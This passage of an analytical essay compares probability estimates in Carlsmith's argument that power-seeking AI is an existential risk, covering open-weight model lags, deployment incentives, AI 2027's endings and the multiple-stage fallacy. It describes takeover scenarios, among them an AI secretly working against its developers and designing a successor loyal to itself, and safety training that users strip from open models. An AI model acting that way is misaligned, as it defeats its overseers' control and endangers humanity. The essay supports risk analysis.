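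The concentration of computing power also supports the anonymous reviewer's view. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Two governments therefore have authority over most of the machines a new developer would need.

### How open-weight models add more actors

Many people outside the companies that can train such models can still deploy them, because Moonshot and several other developers publish their models' weights, the numerical parameters that anyone can download and run on suitable hardware. These open-weight models were a few months behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the delay from the date when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was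 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The delay has been similar for some time. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when Meta released it in 2024, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release in early 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. These figures cover only models that the public can use. As Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the true gap could be larger.

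The gap in hacking ability matters more for takeover risk, and it seems to be somewhat wider. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 performed at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested two earlier open-weight models and found a gap of four to seven months between them and the frontier, down from six to ten through most of 2025. One exercise simulated a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed Anthropic model released less than seven months earlier. The simulated networks had no active defenders. AISI and Epoch AI also used different tests, so their results do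 not show whether the gap has widened since.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot withdraw the model or monitor its use. Users can often remove the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests, and AISI found that such safeguards barely impeded its tests. If such a model were capable enough to be dangerous, Lifland's condition that no actor deploys it would have to hold for everyone with a copy and the hardware to run it, so the anonymous reviewer's point that few can build such systems would provide little reassurance.

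However, copies of one model share its faults and strengths, so their users do not add independent risks as separate developers might. Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 3 trillion parameters, is also far too large to run on an ordinary computer. Defenders have several months to prepare with stronger closed models, but they may not use the time well. In a test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 used Firefox security fixes that developers had published but not yet delivered to users to build working attacks on six versions of the browser, at about $1,000 per attack. This controlled hacking test involved no AI seeking power for itself, but it shows that a defence can exist without reaching people in time.

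The delay also suggests that if the leading companies stopped on their own, the others would catch up within about three to seven months at their current pace. It might take them longer if they depend partly on learning from the leaders' published models. The kind of state Lifland described would require more than one leader holding back a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Moonshot, Amazon and the rest would have to do the same once they could build something equally dangerous, or someone would have to stop them.

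### The race and slowdown endings of *AI 2027*

The same problem shapes *AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo and Lifland published in April 2025 with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose competitors are three to nine months behind. A Chinese developer, DeepCent, is also close. When OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their most advanced AI is working against them, a committee has to decide whether to keep using it, and the story then splits into two endings.

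In the race ending, the committee carries on because it fears losing the lead to China. The AI designs a successor that is loyal to it, and humanity eventually dies. In the slowdown ending, the committee restricts the AI, and OpenBrain builds safer systems whose reasoning people can follow. But OpenBrain can delay only because the American government gives it computing power taken from other American companies, which leaves fewer competitors and extends its lead. DeepCent still builds a misaligned AI, and the safer American systems have to reach a settlement with it.

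The scenario is fiction, so it is not evidence that events would go this way, but it shows what its authors thought restraint would require. In the slowdown ending, the leading developer slows down and safer AI helps deal with a dangerous system built elsewhere. These are the two main parts of Lifland's intermediate win condition.

Lifland's argument also depends on a view about takeoff. If the first APS system could overpower everyone at once, its developer's decision would settle the outcome, and the number of later developers would hardly matter. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of a book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, points out that even supporters of *AI 2027* expect several competing AIs that grow more capable gradually. Lifland's argument is strongest in that kind of world, where people may survive one developer's mistake and still have to prevent the next.

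## The deployment probabilities compared

Kokotajlo and Lifland gave identical probabilities for the three deployment premises, although Kokotajlo argued mainly from short timelines and Lifland from the number of developers. The figures below come from the summary that Carlsmith published with the reviews.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines | 65% | 77% | 65% |
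| 2. Incentives | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| 4. High-impact failures | 65% | 90% | 90% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 95% | 80% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 95% |
| Product of premises 2 to 4 | 21% | 61% | 61% |
| Product of all six | 5.1% | 44% | 30% |
| Overall estimate given | 5% | 65% | 30% |

Both reviewers think it more likely than not that all three deployment premises will hold if APS systems become possible, while Carlsmith puts the chance at about one in five. Lifland had read Kokotajlo's review, so their agreement is weak evidence.

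### How much of the gap comes from deployment

The product of Kokotajlo's probabilities is 8.5 times Carlsmith's, and Lifland's is 5.8 times Carlsmith's. In both cases, the deployment premises contribute a factor of about 2.9. The disempowerment premise accounts for the rest of Lifland's difference, a factor of 2, since he agreed with Carlsmith on timelines and catastrophe. For Kokotajlo, disempowerment contributes a factor of 2.4 and timelines 1.2, while the catastrophe premise makes almost no difference.

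Using the reviewers' deployment figures in Carlsmith's calculation, with his other numbers unchanged, raises his estimate from 5% to about 15%. Using his deployment figures in their calculations lowers Kokotajlo's product from 44% to 15% and Lifland's from 30% to 10%.

Dividing the gap in percentage points is less reliable, because each premise's share depends on the order in which the premises are changed. Replacing Carlsmith's deployment figures with Lifland's adds 10 points to the total if done first and 20 if done last, but it multiplies the total by 2.9 in either order.

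Of the deployment premises, alignment difficulty accounts for a factor of 1.9, high-impact failures for 1.4 and incentives for only 1.1. Carlsmith's doubts about incentives were mostly about whether valuable work requires APS systems at all, so the other two premises, which together account for a factor of 2.6, better reflect what he expected developers to do.

### The larger disagreement over disempowerment

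The largest disagreement is over premise 5, that high-impact failures would grow into full disempowerment. Carlsmith gave this 40%, Lifland 80% and Kokotajlo 95%.

Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, gave a reason for a high figure. He thought few systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but not to kill everyone, so AI development might pass through that range very quickly. Carlsmith was sympathetic and said he had been thinking about revising premise 5 to link the two outcomes more closely.

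Carlsmith and Soares also disagreed about how a disaster would affect public opinion. Carlsmith imagined a rogue AI that crashes the financial system and kills 50 million people before anyone gets it under control. He could easily see this leading to research bans and to nations threatening to bomb each other's computing clusters. Soares agreed that such an event might change minds, but thought so specific a disaster was unlikely to happen.

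Aschenbrenner gave premise 5 a probability of only 20%. He expected rival powers to contain such failures, just as competition already keeps China and Amazon in check. Carlsmith answered that people constantly compete with each other too, yet chimpanzees are powerless compared with humans as a whole.

Premise 5 partly depends on whether developers keep deploying dangerous systems after the first disaster, though it is not one of the deployment premises. The factor of 2.9 may therefore understate how much of the gap comes from different expectations about developers.

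### What the figures cannot separate

None of the six numbers measures competitive pressure. Competitive pressure is one of several influences on Carlsmith's 40% for alignment difficulty, which combines the technical problem with the temptation to deploy. It also affects his figure for high-impact failures.

Suppose, for illustration, that the 40% combines an 80% chance that alignment is technically hard with a 50% chance that, if so, developers will still be tempted to deploy misaligned systems. Raising the second number to 94% gives the reviewers' 75%, so the whole disagreement could be about developers. But if the 40% combines a 50% chance of technical difficulty with an 80% chance of temptation, even raising the second number to 100% would bring the total only to 50%, so most of the disagreement would have to be about the technical problem.

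Carlsmith's shorter version of the argument hints at how he weighed incentives. It drops the incentives premise and lowers the probability of alignment difficulty from 40% to 35%. He explained that a misaligned system is less likely to look attractive to deploy without strong incentives. Combined with his 80% for incentives, these figures imply a probability of only about 15% for alignment difficulty when incentives are weak. This is a rough inference from rounded numbers, and it does not distinguish competitive pressure from the hope of profit.

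Carlsmith doesn't give warning shots a separate probability either, although they affect several premises. Nanda suggested splitting them out, which would have made it easier to see how much of Carlsmith's optimism depended on them.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Kokotajlo's overall estimate of 65% is well above 44%, the product of his probabilities for the six premises. The questionnaire asked for the probability that all six premises are true, so disasters outside the premises should not explain the difference. In a comment below the reviews Carlsmith published, Kokotajlo said his real view was "somewhat more pessimistic" than the product, for reasons relating to the multiple-stage fallacy.

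The fallacy compounds small doubts. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a reply to a blogger of that name, points out that five stages at 90% each multiply to only 59%. For Kokotajlo's total to reach 65%, his last five premises would have to average about 97%, compared with the 89% he gave them. Nobody can tell from the total which premises he set too low. If the whole shortfall came from the three deployment premises, their combined probability would rise from 61% to 91%, 4.4 times Carlsmith's figure.

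He may have reasons besides the fallacy. Carlsmith's summary of the review also lists an "argument from minimal deference to pessimists", which presumably means giving some weight to people who think catastrophe is very likely.

Soares argued more generally that a forecaster who tries to look reasonably uncertain will give each step something like 50%, which produces about 1.5% for any six-step argument and 12.5% for any three-step one. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these, and Soares worried that it came mostly from the method. He also argued that if the first few steps of a prediction come true, they probably share a cause, so the later steps should become much more likely. His example of the error was the forecaster Nate Silver's estimate of Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican nomination.

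To counter the bias, Soares suggested also multiplying out the conditions for survival. For example, humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a research culture that takes alignment seriously. Someone who gave these 50%, 75% and 60% would conclude that the chance of survival was only 22.5%. (These were not his own estimates.)

Carlsmith replied that some claims do have many parts. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, it is right to multiply the probabilities. He thought the argument about AI needed at least two stages (AI arrives, and people fail to survive it) and that three was close to the minimum. He also doubted that survival required everything on Soares's list, since people might survive with less time or a less competent research community.

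But he accepted that a hidden common cause, such as a fast takeoff or general incompetence, could make several premises true together, and he wanted to explore versions of the argument built around such causes. He did not think all the premises were linked this way, because the difficulty of alignment has little to do with how well civilisation responds.

Garfinkel's experience suggests that the bias also affects people who aren't pessimists. His probabilities for the premises multiplied to 0.4%, which surprised him because he would have predicted a couple of percent. He thought the number of steps might have biased the result downward, even if the argument really does have many parts. Carlsmith agreed and said he was considering how to address the problem. Soares also tested himself, and his quick estimates for the six premises multiplied to 69%, compared with 77% for a three-premise version.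 He thought both were too low.

These cases all suggest that Carlsmith's 5% was too low, but they do not show by how much. Direct estimates can also be too high, because people often forget to multiply the probabilities of all the things an argument requires.

### The other reviewers and the superforecasters

Kokotajlo and Lifland gave the deployment premises higher probabilities than most reviewers did. Ten reviewers gave a probability for each of the three premises. When each reviewer's three probabilities are multiplied together, the median result is about 21%, the same as Carlsmith's.

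| Reviewer | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Product of the three | Overall estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares (quick six-premise version) | 100% | 90% | 95% | 86% | over 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 90% | 75% | 90% | 61% | 65% |
| Lifland | 90% | 75% | 90% | 61% | 30% |
| Nanda | 50% | 70% | 63% | 22% | 9% |
| Carlsmith | 80% | 40% | 65% | 21% | 5% |
| Aschenbrenner | 80% | 40% | 65% | 21% | 0.5% |
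| Garfinkel | 80% | 15% | 50% | 6% | 0.4% |
| First anonymous reviewer | 50% | 80% | 10% | 4% | 2% |

Aschenbrenner gave the same deployment figures as Carlsmith, but his overall probability of catastrophe was a tenth of Carlsmith's. He thought APS systems were less likely to arrive by 2070 and failures would be easier to correct. He also gave only a 50% chance that disempowerment would be a catastrophe, since the systems' values might be only subtly wrong or even better than human ones.

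Nanda, who found Carlsmith's account of deployment decisions too rational, reached nearly the same product. He was less confident than Carlsmith that there would be strong incentives and more confident that alignment would be difficult. The first anonymous reviewer thought high-impact failures were unlikely, but gave a 90% chance that they would lead to disempowerment if they happened.

In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put almost the same questions to 21 superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events. Carlsmith added their results to his collection that October. The superforecasters' final medians were 80% for timelines, 90% for incentives, 58% for alignment difficulty, 25% for high-impact failures, 5% for disempowerment and 40% for catastrophe. Their overall estimate was 1%.

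The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about whether developers could build aligned systems, but much less worried about what would follow. Their deployment figures multiply to 13%. All six medians multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of their overall estimate. This gap is weak evidence of the multiple-stage fallacy, because the product of the medians need not equal the median of the forecasters' own products.

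Carlsmith became somewhat more sceptical of his own view but did not move far towards theirs. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how much their record should count on questions about the distant future. He also regarded the last premise as largely a matter of ethics.

### Later estimates

The strongest AI systems of late 2026 largely meet the definition of APS systems, which nearly settles the first premise. Setting its probability to 100% and keeping the other numbers raises Carlsmith's product to 8%, Lifland's to 46% and Kokotajlo's to 57%. These figures are probably too low by Kokotajlo's reasoning, because his probabilities for the later premises averaged over all the dates when such systems might arrive, and he thought early arrival was the most dangerous.

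Carlsmith had already raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022, without giving new figures for the premises. Either adopting Lifland's 80% for disempowerment or moderately increasing the deployment figures would have been enough to produce such a rise. In late 2025 Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. He wrote then that companies like Anthropic were building technology with a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's entire future.

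Lifland's figure of 35% or 40% for misalignment alone dates from an interview published in February 2023. Hamamoto (2026) reports in *Don't misread what the 70% means* that Kokotajlo, in a more recent interview on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, gave a 70% chance that things go "horribly wrong", which could include disasters outside Carlsmith's six premises. Hamamoto's article appeared in August, before Kokotajlo's timelines shortened in November. In another interview that year, which Rodriguez and Cox summarised, Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028.
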